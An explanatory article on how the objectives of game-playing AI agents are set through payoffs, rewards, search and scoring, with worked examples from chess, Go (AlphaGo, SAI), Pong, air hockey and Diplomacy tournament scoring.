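# How the Objectives of Competitive Game-Playing AI Agents Are Specified

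## How a game-playing agent is given an objective

A game-playing agent is a computer program that chooses moves in a game. Its objective is whatever its designers have built, trained or told it to achieve. The best-known agents were designed to win, but a chess or Go program can also aim for a draw, a large score or a close finish, or choose the moves a human beginner would make. People determine which of these it does through the numbers and instructions they supply.

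The basic design dates back at least to *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950), which described how a general-purpose computer could score positions, look ahead and pick a move. Later programs learned much of what Shannon expected a programmer to write by hand. AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, used position judgements learned from data to beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil in October 2015. The vocabulary for such agents comes partly from game theory, the mathematics of decisions that affect other players, and partly from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward.

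### Games, payoffs and policies

In game theory a game consists of players, the moves open to each of them, and a payoff, which is the value each player receives for the final result. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) the usual payoffs are +1 for the player who completes a line, −1 for the other player, and 0 for both if the board fills up first. One player's gain always equals the other's loss, which makes this a zero-sum game. Because the second player's payoff is always the first player's with the sign reversed, one table can describe the whole game, as He and Cevher (2023), in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, point out. For rock-paper-scissors the payoffs to the player who chooses the row are:

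| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Whether a game is zero-sum depends on the payoffs, not the rules of play. If a father playing noughts and crosses wants his young daughter to win, both get a payoff of +1 when she completes a line. The rules are the same, but the game is now general-sum because the payoffs no longer add up to zero. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses general-sum payoffs for settings that mix cooperation with competition, and notes that payoffs in purely competitive settings usually add up to zero. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that maximises its own payoff never has a reason to help its opponent.

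A policy is a player's rule for choosing a move in each position, and it may involve chance. In rock-paper-scissors, "always play rock" is a policy, and so is "play each move with probability one third". A best response is the policy that scores highest on average against a particular opponent. Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper then scores an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25 a round, while rock scores 0 and scissors scores −0.25, so the best response is to play paper every time.

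Always playing paper would lose every round to an opponent who switched to scissors. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which every policy is a best response to the others. Each player's policy in that set is called an equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose among the three moves at random with equal probability, and neither can gain by changing. This strategy guarantees an average score of 0 against any opponent, but it also earns only 0 against one who always plays rock, whom paper would beat every round.

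### Minimax

Noughts and crosses is played over several moves, so a player has to consider the opponent's replies. In the position below, crosses is to move, and the letters mark the empty squares.

```
X | O | X
--+---+--
O | O | a
--+---+--
b | X | c
```

Crosses can play in any of three squares, noughts can then play in either of the remaining two, and crosses fills the last square if nobody has won. The payoffs to crosses are as follows.

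| Crosses plays | Payoff for each reply by noughts | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|
| a | b: +1, c: 0 | 0 |
| b | a: −1, c: 0 | −1 |
| c | a: −1, b: +1 | −1 |

Minimax computes the right-hand column and uses it to choose a move. It assumes that noughts will pick the reply that is worst for crosses, so it gives each of crosses' moves its lowest payoff, then selects the move whose lowest payoff is highest. Here that move is a, which blocks noughts' middle row and secures at least a draw. In a longer game, minimax works back from the finished positions to the present one, taking the maximum payoff when the agent is to move and the minimum when the opponent is.

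The result, 0, is the value of this position under perfect play. A value function gives the payoff the agent can expect from each position. This payoff depends on how both sides will play. If noughts chose its replies by tossing a coin, crosses could still play a and would win half the time and draw the other half, so the position would be worth 0.5.

Shannon illustrated minimax with a chess tree of the same depth, in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The lowest scores after White's moves are +1, −7 and −6, so White chooses the first move. These scores are estimates because the calculation stops long before the game ends. Shannon estimated that chess has about 10^120 possible continuations from the opening position, far too many for any machine to follow to the end. His program would therefore stop after a few moves and apply an evaluation function, a formula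 that counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small adjustments for factors such as weak pawns and freedom of movement. The formula represents the aim of checkmate by counting 200 for the king, more than all the other pieces together. Minimax thus uses the actual outcome at the ends of the tree where the game has finished, and an evaluation in its place where the game has not.

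### Learning from results and sampling games

Shannon chose the numbers in his formula himself. A learning agent gets them from experience, and its designers instead supply a reward function, a rule that gives the agent a number during training for what happens in the game. For noughts and crosses, the rule might give +1 for completing a line, −1 for losing and 0 before the game ends. If a designer added a small reward for taking the centre square, the reward would no longer be the same as the payoff. AlphaGo's reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every earlier move.

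The experience often comes from self-play, in which the agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. A noughts-and-crosses program can play both sides of thousands of games and make the winning side's moves a little more likely each time. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, by Silver, Huang and colleagues, describes such a procedure for AlphaGo. Its policy network, a large adjustable function that turns a board position into a probability for each legal move, played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each batch of games, the training procedure adjusted the network towards moves that had led to wins. The resulting network then played itself to produce 30 million positions, each from a different game. A second network, the value network, learned from these positions to predict the winner.

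During a game, AlphaGo combines its networks using Monte Carlo tree search, which samples continuations instead of examining them all as minimax would. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves already in the tree. At every step it chooses the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus, which is larger for moves that a policy network rates as probable and shrinks as the search visits them. When the simulation reaches the edge of the tree, it may add to the tree there. It evaluates the position with the value network's prediction and with a quick playout to the end of the game, which scores +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The version of AlphaGo that did best in tests gave the two evaluations equal weight. The search then uses the result to update the average of every move along the path. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move that the search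 has visited most. Outcome values enter the search directly at the end of each playout and indirectly through the games from which the value network learned. Because +1 and −1 are the only outcomes, an average converts directly into a chance of winning. AlphaGo resigns when its best average falls below −0.8, which corresponds to a 10% chance.

### Four places where an objective is set

"The agent's objective" can therefore refer to several things, and designers can set them separately.

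One way to give an agent an objective is through the reward in training. AlphaGo illustrates this clearly because Silver and colleagues trained two policy networks with the same structure. The first learned to predict human experts' moves, and did so correctly for 57% of positions it had not seen. The second started as an exact copy of the first, then learned from the results of self-play, and won more than 80% of its games against the first. Predicting good players' moves is therefore a different objective from beating them, though it is useful preparation.

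An agent's objective can also be specified as the value that its search maximises at play time. Shannon's design involves no training, so its objective consists of the evaluation function and the instruction to maximise it. Shannon observed that a programmer could change the machine's style by altering the function's coefficients. For example, a heavier weight on positional weaknesses would produce a positional player. Changing the depth of calculation would change the strength of play without changing how positions are scored.

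The assumption about the opponent also shapes what an agent does, but it is easy to miss because it looks like a statement of fact. In the earlier noughts-and-crosses position, if crosses knows that noughts always overlooks square a, crosses should play c. Noughts will then play b, the only square it still considers, and crosses will win by completing the right-hand column. The minimax choice, a, would still let noughts draw. The best move changes because crosses expects a different reply, although the payoffs are the same.

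A user can also give an objective to a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text, through an instruction. The user can describe a position and ask the model to win, to teach, or to give a child a chance. Each request sets a different objective for the same game and the same trained model without changing any reward or search, though the model may not play accordingly.

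An agent's search can work against the objective its network was trained on. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess, shogi and Go, also has a network that predicts the winner, and its search looks for moves with a high predicted value. Fujita (2021), in *AlphaDDA*, took networks trained in this way for Connect Four and Othello, left their weights unchanged, and attached searches meant to give weaker opponents a balanced game. In one version, AlphaDDA3, the search favours positions whose value is the opposite of the recent average. Suppose this average is +0.6, meaning the agent is well ahead, and three available moves lead to positions valued at +0.8, +0.1 and −0.6. AlphaZero's search would favour +0.8, a search for a level position would take +0.1, and AlphaDDA3's would favour −0.6, giving the lead away. All three searches use the same prediction of who will win, so calling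 AlphaDDA3 "trained to win" would describe its network accurately but give a misleading account of its play. AlphaDDA3 also replaces the assumption of a perfect opponent with the assumption that the other player will go on producing positions of about the same value as before.

### The objective and the measure of success

People usually judge a finished agent by a measure of their own, which may differ from the agent's objective. For AlphaGo the two were similar: its training rewarded wins, and Silver and colleagues reported that it won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. They differ more in Fujita's work. Its stated purpose is to keep human players interested, but the search selects moves to reach certain position values within a game, and Fujita tuned the settings to make the agent's win and loss rates against other programs as nearly equal as possible. Equal rates over many games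 do not show that any single game was close, let alone that a person would have enjoyed it.

The commonest measure of playing strength is the Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. It turns the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. The formula, which FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* gives as a close approximation to the tables of the international chess federation, is

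E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where D is the player's lead in rating points. With a lead of 200 points the exponent is −0.5, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and E comes to 1/1.316, or about 0.76. The stronger player should thus collect some 76 points from 100 games. Only differences carry meaning, since the scale itself, in the words of FIDE (2023), is "an arbitrary one". After a game the rating moves by the actual score minus the expected score, multiplied by a constant called the K-factor, as ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* explains. With a K-factor of 10, the favourite in this example gains 2.4 points for a win and loses 2.6 for a draw.

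Researchers use the same scale for programs. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo and its rivals on it and noted that a gap of 230 points means a 79% chance of winning. An expected score is less informative in chess, where draws are common, because different results can produce the same score. A player can reach 0.76 over 100 games with 76 wins and 24 losses, or with 52 wins, 48 draws and no losses. The two records are equal for rating purposes because a draw counts as half a win. An agent whose objective gives draws a different value may play in a way that its rating does not show.

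## The values put on a win, a draw and a loss

The values designers assign to results determine how much risk an agent should take and, in some games, whether it has any reason to compete. A draw is the simplest example, because a player who can force one often has to decide whether to give it up for a chance of winning.

### The value of a draw

Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss 0 and a draw d. An agent can take a guaranteed draw or play a risky line that wins 40% of the time and otherwise loses. The risky line is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 on average, so the agent should choose it only if d is below 0.4. In chess a draw is worth ½, so the agent should take the draw. Football leagues commonly award 3 points for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Dividing these values by 3 makes d one third without changing any of the agent's choices, so under this scoring the agent should choose the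 risky line.

The choice between a certain draw and a riskier line depends on where the draw's value lies between a loss and a win, given by d = (draw − loss) / (win − loss). Payoffs of +1, 0 and −1 give d = ½, as do payoffs of 1, ½ and 0, so both lead to the same play. If the risky line may itself end in a draw, the agent can leave out those games and compare d with its share of wins among the rest. For example, a line with 30% wins, 40% draws and 30% losses wins half of its decisive games, so it is worth the same as a certain draw when d is ½ and more when d is ⅓ (0.43 against 0.33).

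The two 100-game records with the same Elo score have different totals under 3-1-0 scoring. The player with 76 wins and 24 losses gets 228 points, and the player with 52 wins and 48 draws gets 204.

Scoring 3 points for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss also makes the game non-zero-sum, because the two players' points total 3 after a decisive game but only 2 after a draw. Two equally strong players average 1.5 points each from decisive games and 1 from draws, so both gain by avoiding draws. They could also agree to win one game each, which would give each player 3 points over two games instead of the 2 from two draws. If a win is worth 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, the total is always 1, so the players can't both gain from such an agreement. Some chess engines also have a "contempt" setting, which adjusts the value of a draw according to the opponent.

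### Scoring and conceding in air hockey

In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Orsula (2024) varied the reward for scoring to make agents bolder or more cautious. Orsula trained three agents that differed only in this reward, using the same algorithm and network for each. The agents controlled a robot arm in simulated 15-minute matches against another arm. A robot committed a fault if it left the puck on its own side for more than 15 seconds, and it lost a point for every three faults.

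| Agent | Scoring a goal | Conceding a goal | Causing a fault | An all-or-nothing attack pays if the chance of scoring is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | +2/3 | −1 | −1/3 | above 0.6 |
| Aggressive | +1 | −1 | −1/3 | above 0.5 |
| Defensive | 0 | −1 | −1/3 | never high enough |

The last column follows from the rewards. Suppose an attack leads to a goal for the agent with probability p and otherwise to a goal against it, while holding back is worth 0. If scoring is worth G and conceding is worth −1, the attack is worth pG − (1 − p), which is positive when p is greater than 1 / (1 + G). This threshold is 0.6 for G = 2/3 and 0.5 for G = 1. For G = 0 it is 1, so attacking is never better than holding back.

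The puck cannot stay on the agent's side for long, so holding back can be worth less than 0. If the only alternative to attacking is a certain fault, the agent compares the attack's expected value with −1/3, and the thresholds drop to 0.4 for the balanced agent and one third for the aggressive one. Even the defensive agent should then attack if its chance of scoring is above two thirds, because attacking can avoid the fault even though a goal adds nothing to its score.

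Orsula stopped using equal weights for scoring and conceding as the default after seeing how the agents played, although equal weights seem natural because each goal changes the score by one. The agents kept the mallet near the centre of the table and tried eagerly to intercept the puck, which brought diminishing returns and let in goals, especially against unfamiliar opponents. An agent learns how likely an attack is to succeed from the opponents it meets in training, so it may overestimate its chances against a new one. A threshold of 0.6 leaves some room for that error. This explanation fits Orsula's account, but Orsula gives no match results comparing different sets of rewards.

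The aggressive agent remained useful when the team was losing, because a team that is behind late in a match has little to lose by conceding again if the margin of defeat doesn't count. For the tournament, Orsula combined all three agents: the balanced one played most of the match, the aggressive one took over when the opponent led, and the defensive one protected a large lead. The combined agent came second of seven teams. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (2024), by the contest's organisers Liu, Günster and colleagues, attributes the winning team's success mostly to faster and more accurate hitting, so the ranking is weak evidence about the choice of rewards.

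### From competition to cooperation in Pong

In the earlier paper *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues trained pairs of agents on the video game Pong, in which two players each move a paddle up and down to return a ball. Each agent had its own Deep Q-Network, a neural network that estimates from the screen image how much future reward each action will bring. The researchers changed one number, ρ (rho), the reward for putting the ball past the other player. At the lowest value of ρ, a player lost as much by scoring as by conceding, whereas none of the air hockey agents lost anything by scoring.

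| | Left player scores | Right player scores |
|---|---|---|
| **Left player's reward** | ρ | −1 |
| **Right player's reward** | −1 | ρ |

With ρ = 1, the game is ordinary, zero-sum Pong. With ρ = −1, both players lose a point whenever the ball goes out, whoever missed it, so their interests coincide. As ρ falls from 1 to −1, the incentive to beat the other player falls from 2 to 0, since an agent gains 1 + ρ by scoring instead of conceding. The players' combined loss on each missed ball is 1 − ρ, which rises from 0 to 2.

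Tampuu and colleagues trained a pair of agents for 50 rounds of 250,000 time steps at each of nine values of ρ. They then had each pair play ten games and counted how often the paddles hit the ball before someone scored, how often the ball struck a wall between hits, and how many frames passed before the scorer served again.

| ρ | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per paddle hit | Frames before serving |
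|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.6 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.2 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.5 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.7 | 0.01 | 393 |

The competitive agents served quickly and played angled shots off the walls. At ρ = −1, the agents sent the ball straight across, and in some rallies both paddles settled at the top edge of the screen and kept the ball in play almost indefinitely. The average of 654.7 hits has a standard deviation of 543 because only some rallies reached this pattern.

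As ρ fell, rallies first became shorter, then lengthened a little, then jumped from about 6 hits to more than 400 between ρ = −0.5 and ρ = −0.75. A pair that never chooses to serve still restarts after a little over 400 frames, because the agents make occasional random moves. Serving times were already close to this figure at ρ = 0 and stayed close to it at lower values, so these agents had in effect stopped starting points. At ρ = 0, scoring earns nothing and conceding gives a reward of −1, so an agent does best by not playing.

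Two equally good players each score half the points, so their average reward per point is (ρ − 1) / 2. This is negative for any ρ below 1, which should give both a reason to delay serving. At ρ = 0.5 the average is −0.25, yet those agents served promptly, probably because they overestimated their future rewards. In the zero-sum version, Tampuu and colleagues found that both networks usually predicted rewards near 0.5 when about 0 was realistic. The researchers expected more accurate estimates to produce clear cooperation at higher values of ρ. The values at which behaviour changed therefore depend partly on the 2015 learning method, and the spread across ten games does not show how much another training run would differ.

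### Changing whose rewards count

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) uses the same method, with a reward of +1 for scoring and −2 for conceding. Each point lowers the pair's total reward by 1, but the player who scores still gains. With these same payoffs, agents trained on their own rewards tried to score, while agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards hit the ball gently back and forth.

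In test games of fixed length, two cooperative agents playing each other averaged −1 each, and two selfish agents averaged −7 each. A cooperative agent facing a selfish one scored about −25. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore built an agent that uses both policies. It rallies until it estimates that its partner has gained too much by departing from cooperation, plays selfishly long enough to cancel the gain, and then resumes rallying. Two such agents averaged −2 each, and one facing a selfish opponent scored about −8, almost as well as a selfish agent would have.

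Designers can also move agents from individual to shared rewards in steps. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, let each agent keep a share s of its reward and divided the rest equally among the others. They began with agents trained at s = 1 (pure self-interest) and lowered s until the group did about as well as it ever would. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back more slowly the fewer are left. At s = 0.33, an agent's own apple counted about three times as much to it as another agent's, and the agents still stripped the trees, for an average group total of 295. At s = 0.29, it counted about two and a half times as much, and the agents stopped stripping the trees and averaged a group total of 540.

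In Clean Up, where apples grow only if someone cleans a river, the change came between 0.29 and 0.25, and one agent became a full-time cleaner whose reward came from its share of the others' apples. In a third game, where agents collect mushrooms, sharing rewards did not help. The mushrooms that benefited everyone also gave a selfish agent the most reward in the long run, but agents trained from the start in a full group did not learn this. Poor cooperation can thus come from poor learning, which changing the payoffs may not fix.

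Experiments with language models give another reason not to infer behaviour from payoffs alone. *Coopshift* (2026) had copies of the same model play each other and varied how much a player gave up by cooperating. In every symmetric game with two choices, models further trained on example answers cooperated less than the original models at all four payoff settings shown. In a public goods game, where players contribute to a shared pot, the gap grew from 16.6 to 23.5 percentage points as players gave up more by contributing.

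### Three or more players

In games with more than two players, payoffs also affect whom a player sides with. The many scoring systems for the board game Diplomacy illustrate this. Seven players each control a European power and negotiate freely with one another. A player who holds 18 of the 34 supply centres wins outright, which players call a solo. Otherwise the survivors can agree to a draw. Tournament organisers convert these results into points, and the World Diplomacy Database classifies their systems by whether they count draws, centres, rank or a mixture.

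Under winner-takes-all scoring, also called draw-size scoring, a player who wins outright (a solo) takes all the points, and the players in a draw share them equally. Sum-of-squares scoring squares each survivor's number of centres and divides the points in proportion to the results. teccles (2020), in *Scoring systems*, proposed leaving out the squaring. Here is how 100 points would be divided in a drawn game used as an example in *Tournament Scoring* (2020), a series of blog posts.

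| Power | Centres | Draw-size | Proportional | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 12 | 25 | 35.3 | 45.9 |
| Russia | 9 | 25 | 26.5 | 25.8 |
| Turkey | 8 | 25 | 23.5 | 20.4 |
| Italy | 5 | 25 | 14.7 | 8.0 |

Under draw-size scoring, the earlier calculation applies with d equal to one divided by the number of survivors. A player sure of a place in this four-way draw should try for a solo only if the chance of success is above 25%, assuming that failure means losing everything. The three players other than Italy have a safer way to gain, because each gets 33.3 points if they can eliminate Italy. Players call this draw-whittling. The instalment of *Tournament Scoring* (2020) on draw size reports that alliances rarely break and players avoid risky strategies. JECE (2022) likewise complains in *Moderate scoring systems* that winner-takes-all players set up a defensive line, or agree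 to a draw even earlier, instead of going for the win. These are experienced players' impressions, not measurements, though the arithmetic supports them.

Organisers can restore the appeal of a solo by raising its value. *Scoring in Diplomacy Tournaments* notes that most systems award the same total for a solo as for a draw, such as 60 points for a solo and 15 for each player in a four-way draw. If the solo earned 90, the chance of success needed to justify attempting it would fall from one in four to one in six. Diplomacy World's *Proposed DipCon Scoring System* instead takes points from the largest power in a large draw, to make settling less attractive to the player best placed to win.

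Scoring a draw by centre count gives the survivors a reason to keep taking centres from each other. If England takes one more centre from Russia, its score rises by 2.9 points under proportional scoring and by 6.6 under sum of squares. Small powers, however, have little reason to hold out for a draw. A survivor with a single centre in a four-way draw gets 25 points under draw-size scoring, 2.9 under proportional scoring, and about 0.3 under sum of squares if the others hold 13, 11 and 9. That player loses almost nothing by helping someone else to a solo win, and may do so to deny points to a rival.

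The systems also differ in how they make players treat the leader. Suppose Turkey takes a centre from England, the leader. Under proportional scoring, Russia's score does not change, so Russia has no reason to help. Under sum of squares, Russia's score rises from 25.8 to 26.3 because the total of the squares has fallen. One of the replies to teccles considers this an advantage of squaring, since everyone gains when the leader loses ground. But the gain is small, and Russia would gain far more by taking a centre for itself.

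Rank scoring concentrates the reward on first place. Under one proposal, *Two Tier Scoring*, a player who leads a drawn game with at least 14 centres gets half the points, and the other survivors split the rest evenly. With centres divided 14, 9, 6 and 5, the leader gets 50 points and the other three get 16.7 each. A player therefore gains nothing by moving from fourth to second, but a great deal by overtaking the leader. If the points are shared more evenly once the leader falls to 13, the other three also all benefit from taking a centre from the leader, whoever gets it.

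Mixed systems can give players conflicting incentives. Tribute, a tournament system, rewards both leading the board and sharing a draw with few other players. According to another reply in the thread started by teccles, capturing a centre brings 2 points if it belongs to the leader and 1 if it belongs to anyone else, while eliminating a survivor brings between 1.6 and 11 points, with the largest gains when few players remain. A player with no hope of first place may therefore do better by joining the leader against the weakest power than by attacking the leader.

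Another objection in the same discussion is that counting centres can penalise players who still hope to win. To reach 18 centres, a power usually has to break through the line at which its opponents could otherwise hold it indefinitely, and it may have to give up a centre to do so. A power that has crossed the line and has eight centres is better placed to win than one that has nine but has not crossed, yet any system that counts centres gives the second player more points if the game stops there.

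## Winning against winning by a larger margin

A game of Go, like a game of Diplomacy, can end with a count as well as a winner. Two players place stones on a grid to surround territory, and the player with more points wins. White gets a bonus for moving second, called komi, usually 7.5 points; the half point rules out draws. AlphaGo's reward ignored the score margin, so a win by half a point counted as much as a win by fifty. Its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero kept this objective for Go, and so did Leela Zero, an open-source program built on the same design. These programs often won by less than they could have.

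### Why designers left out the margin

Suppose a program can choose between two moves. Move A wins by 1 point 95% of the time and otherwise loses by 1. Move B wins by 20 points 60% of the time and otherwise loses by 20.

| | Chance of winning | Average result (win +1, loss −1) | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Move A** | 95% | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 | 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.9 |
| **Move B** | 60% | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.2 | 0.60 × 20 − 0.40 × 20 = 4 |

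A program that maximises wins plays move A, while one that maximises its average margin plays move B and loses eight times as often. The second program would still prefer B if B won only 53% of the time, because B's average margin would then be 1.2, which is still higher than A's.

*SAI*, by Morandin, Amato and colleagues, introduced a Go program of that name on a 7×7 board and gives a reason not to reward AlphaGo-style programs with the score. Their search averages the values of many positions, so if those values were scores, a small chance of a huge win could outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point. A second *SAI* paper, also by Morandin, Amato and colleagues, on the 9×9 board, adds that training on the score could be unstable because a single point can change the winner. A network that predicts margins makes a one-point error both when it mistakes a lead of 30.5 for 29.5 and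 when it mistakes a lead of 0.5 for a deficit of 0.5, but only the second error changes who wins.

### Why the programs gave away points

Morandin and colleagues cite moves 210 and 214 of a game in *Invisible*, Antti Törmänen's book on AlphaGo, as examples of AlphaGo's weak endgame moves. They also had two strong amateurs review 20 of Leela Zero's 9×9 wins against a weaker program. The reviewers, who did not know which program had played, found suboptimal moves in nine of the games.

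One explanation is that the program gives up points to make a win more likely. Suppose it leads by 10 points and can raise its chance of winning from 96% to 99% by giving up 3 points to end a complicated fight. That move is correct for a program whose objective counts only the result, even though it reduces the margin.

The other explanation is indifference between moves that are equally certain to win. If one move certainly wins by 10.5 points and another by 7.5, both have a value of +1. AlphaGo's search gives a bonus to moves that the policy network rates as probable, and this bonus then decides which of the two the program examines most and plays. If it plays the second, it gives up 3 points without becoming more likely to win. Under both explanations, the small winning margin is a by-product, whereas in agents built to keep a game close it is intended.

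Giving up points for safety and giving them up out of indifference to the margin can look the same in a game record. Telling them apart requires comparing the program's estimated chance of winning after the move it played with its estimate for the move that kept the points. A clearly higher estimate for the move it played suggests safety, and equal estimates suggest indifference. Safety cannot explain a point wasted at the very end of a game, when the program has worked out every continuation.

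An agent that is indifferent to its margin of victory can also lose games it would otherwise have won. Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020) note in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* that slack moves occasionally lose an advantage. A program's estimates contain errors, and a larger lead protects it against a later mistake.

Schmidt and colleagues demonstrated a related problem in a small game with two chess kings on a board 3 squares wide and 9 long. A player wins by reaching the far end or capturing the other king, and the game is a draw after 180 moves. Agents rewarded only with +1, 0 or −1 for the result took a long time to stop making moves that kept a winning position but delayed the win until the game was drawn. Each delaying move led to the same reward as a faster one if the agent eventually won.

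### Training on the score

A perfect Go player would win every winnable game whether it maximised its margin or aimed only to win. Go involves no chance or hidden information, so the best margin a player can force is positive exactly when the player can force a win. Many Go programmers nevertheless believed that training on the score did not work.

Researchers tested this belief by training a 9×9 version of Leela Zero, called LZS, to predict the final score difference instead of the winner. They compared it with SAI networks that had learned from wins and losses using the same training procedure. Networks from the two programs played 207 matches of 20 games each, with pairings based on rough ratings.

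LZS learned to play valid Go but remained much weaker than SAI. After about 200,000 training games, it trailed SAI by roughly 1,500 Elo points at each comparable stage. Under the Elo formula, LZS would win about one game in 5,600 against SAI, though this figure is extrapolated from the ratings. The comparison rests on one training run of each kind, but the gap is too large to be explained by ordinary variation between matches. LZS also stopped improving early, and a larger network introduced after 900,000 games brought no relevant gain over the next 400,000.

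A strong amateur who studied LZS's games found that LZS could not sacrifice points to improve its chances of winning. The researchers' theory explains why this matters. They replaced the complexity of Go with chance, so that each move leads to a range of possible margins. How a player should treat that range depends on who is ahead. If the margins follow a bell curve, the chances of winning are as follows.

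| Expected margin | Chance of winning if the standard deviation is 5 points | Chance of winning if it is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points ahead | 84% | 69% |
| 5 points behind | 16% | 31% |

A player who is ahead should reduce uncertainty, and a player who is behind should increase it. A program that maximises the average margin ignores uncertainty. It would choose a move with an expected lead of 5 points and a standard deviation of 5, which wins 84% of the time, over one with an expected lead of 4 and a standard deviation of 3, which wins 91%.

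Go involves no chance, but a program with limited search cannot calculate exactly how a complicated position will end. The theory therefore treats uncertainty about a position as randomness in the game. The researchers checked this step on an AlphaZero-style program with a human expert's help, but this check provides weaker evidence than the matches.

The opposite result appears in Carcassonne, a board game in which players draw tiles at random and place them to score points. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) compared two Monte Carlo tree searches with 400 simulations each. One received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and the other received the difference in scores. The search rewarded with the score difference won 48 games to 2 when it moved second and 45 to 4 when it moved first.

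Carcassonne involves chance, so the argument about uncertainty applies there too, but something else evidently outweighed it. With so few simulations, a program can only roughly estimate its chance of winning, and the margins of the simulated games provide extra information about which moves are good. The search settings may also explain part of the gap. Score differences are much larger than +1 and −1, so unless the designer rescales the bonus for exploring other moves, the search concentrates more on the moves that already look best. The result shows that the score can be a better guide for a weak search, but it does not establish why.

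A score that does not decide the winner is a riskier objective. In the strategy game StarCraft II, players win by destroying the enemy's base, but the game also keeps a running score. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) found that an agent trying to raise this score could miss its best opportunity to attack the base. Rewarding only the result worked well against easy opponents but relatively poorly against a hard one.

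### SAI: asking for a win with fewer points

SAI is a modified version of Leela Zero that still learns from wins and losses. Its network predicts the chance of winning for any number of bonus points, using an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + k + x))).

Here α is the player's expected lead on the board, k is the komi (positive for White and negative for Black), and x is a number of imaginary bonus points. The network also predicts β, which is higher when the final margin is more certain. The actual chance of winning is P(0). To estimate its chance of winning by more than n points, the program sets x to −n.

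The curve shows why a leading program becomes indifferent. With β = 0.5, giving away one point has the following effect.

| Expected lead, including komi | Chance of winning | Chance after giving away a point | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 37.8% | 12.2 |
| 5 | 92.4% | 88.1% | 4.3 |
| 10 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 0.4 |
| 15 | 99.945% | 99.909% | 0.036 |

At a lead of 15, an ordinary error in the network's estimate can easily hide the effect of a wasted point. The same happens when the program is far behind. In an extended version of the 9×9 paper, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) compare this with the vanishing gradient, a problem in neural network training where the signal for improvement becomes too small to follow.

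SAI can avoid the flat parts of the curve by evaluating positions as if the game were closer than it is. A setting λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, controls how much closer. The program estimates its chance of winning, p, in the current position. It then computes a target chance, λ × 0.5 + (1 − λ) × p, and finds the number of bonus points at which the curve gives this target. A second setting, μ (mu), no larger than λ, gives another number of bonus points in the same way. During the search, the program values each position by its average chance of winning over all the bonuses between these two numbers.

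For the 10-point lead in the table, λ = 1 sets the target at 50%, which requires a bonus of −10. With μ = 0, the other end of the range is 0, so the program averages its chances of winning over every imaginary penalty from 0 to 10 points. If β stays the same, giving away a point lowers the value of the position by 5.5 percentage points instead of 0.4. With λ and μ both at 1, the loss is 12.2 percentage points, because the program treats every position as level and tries to gain as many points as possible.

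SAI calculates the range of bonuses at the current position and uses it for the whole search. If it recalculated the range at each future position, it would give itself a bonus wherever a blunder had put it behind, which would make the blunder look less serious.

The network cannot learn the curve from games with a single komi. Morandin and colleagues therefore varied the komi and restarted some training games from intermediate positions, with a new komi that made the position about even. In the 9×9 version, one game in three began this way. These games added training positions with a large lead on the board but an uncertain result, and also prepared the network for games with an unusual komi.

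Morandin and colleagues tested three strong SAI networks against themselves and against W3, an earlier network that they judged better than a strong amateur but weaker than a professional. The table gives averages for the strong networks playing White. These networks used the adjusted values only when their estimated chance of winning was above 50%.

| Settings | Wins against itself | Margin when winning | Wins against W3 | Margin when winning |
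|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, μ = 0 | 69.2% | 8.9 | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| λ = 0.5, μ = 0 | 64.2% | 17.5 | 97.7% | 17.7 |
| λ = 1, μ = 0 | 60.8% | 18.7 | 95.5% | 24.2 |
| λ = 1, μ = 0.5 | 52.5% | 22.4 | 90.7% | 36.2 |

At λ = 0.5, SAI's average winning margin against the weaker opponent more than doubled, with no measurable drop in its win rate. Against an equal opponent, the same setting lowered its win rate by 5 percentage points. The margins cover only the games that SAI won, so they do not show how heavily it lost the others.

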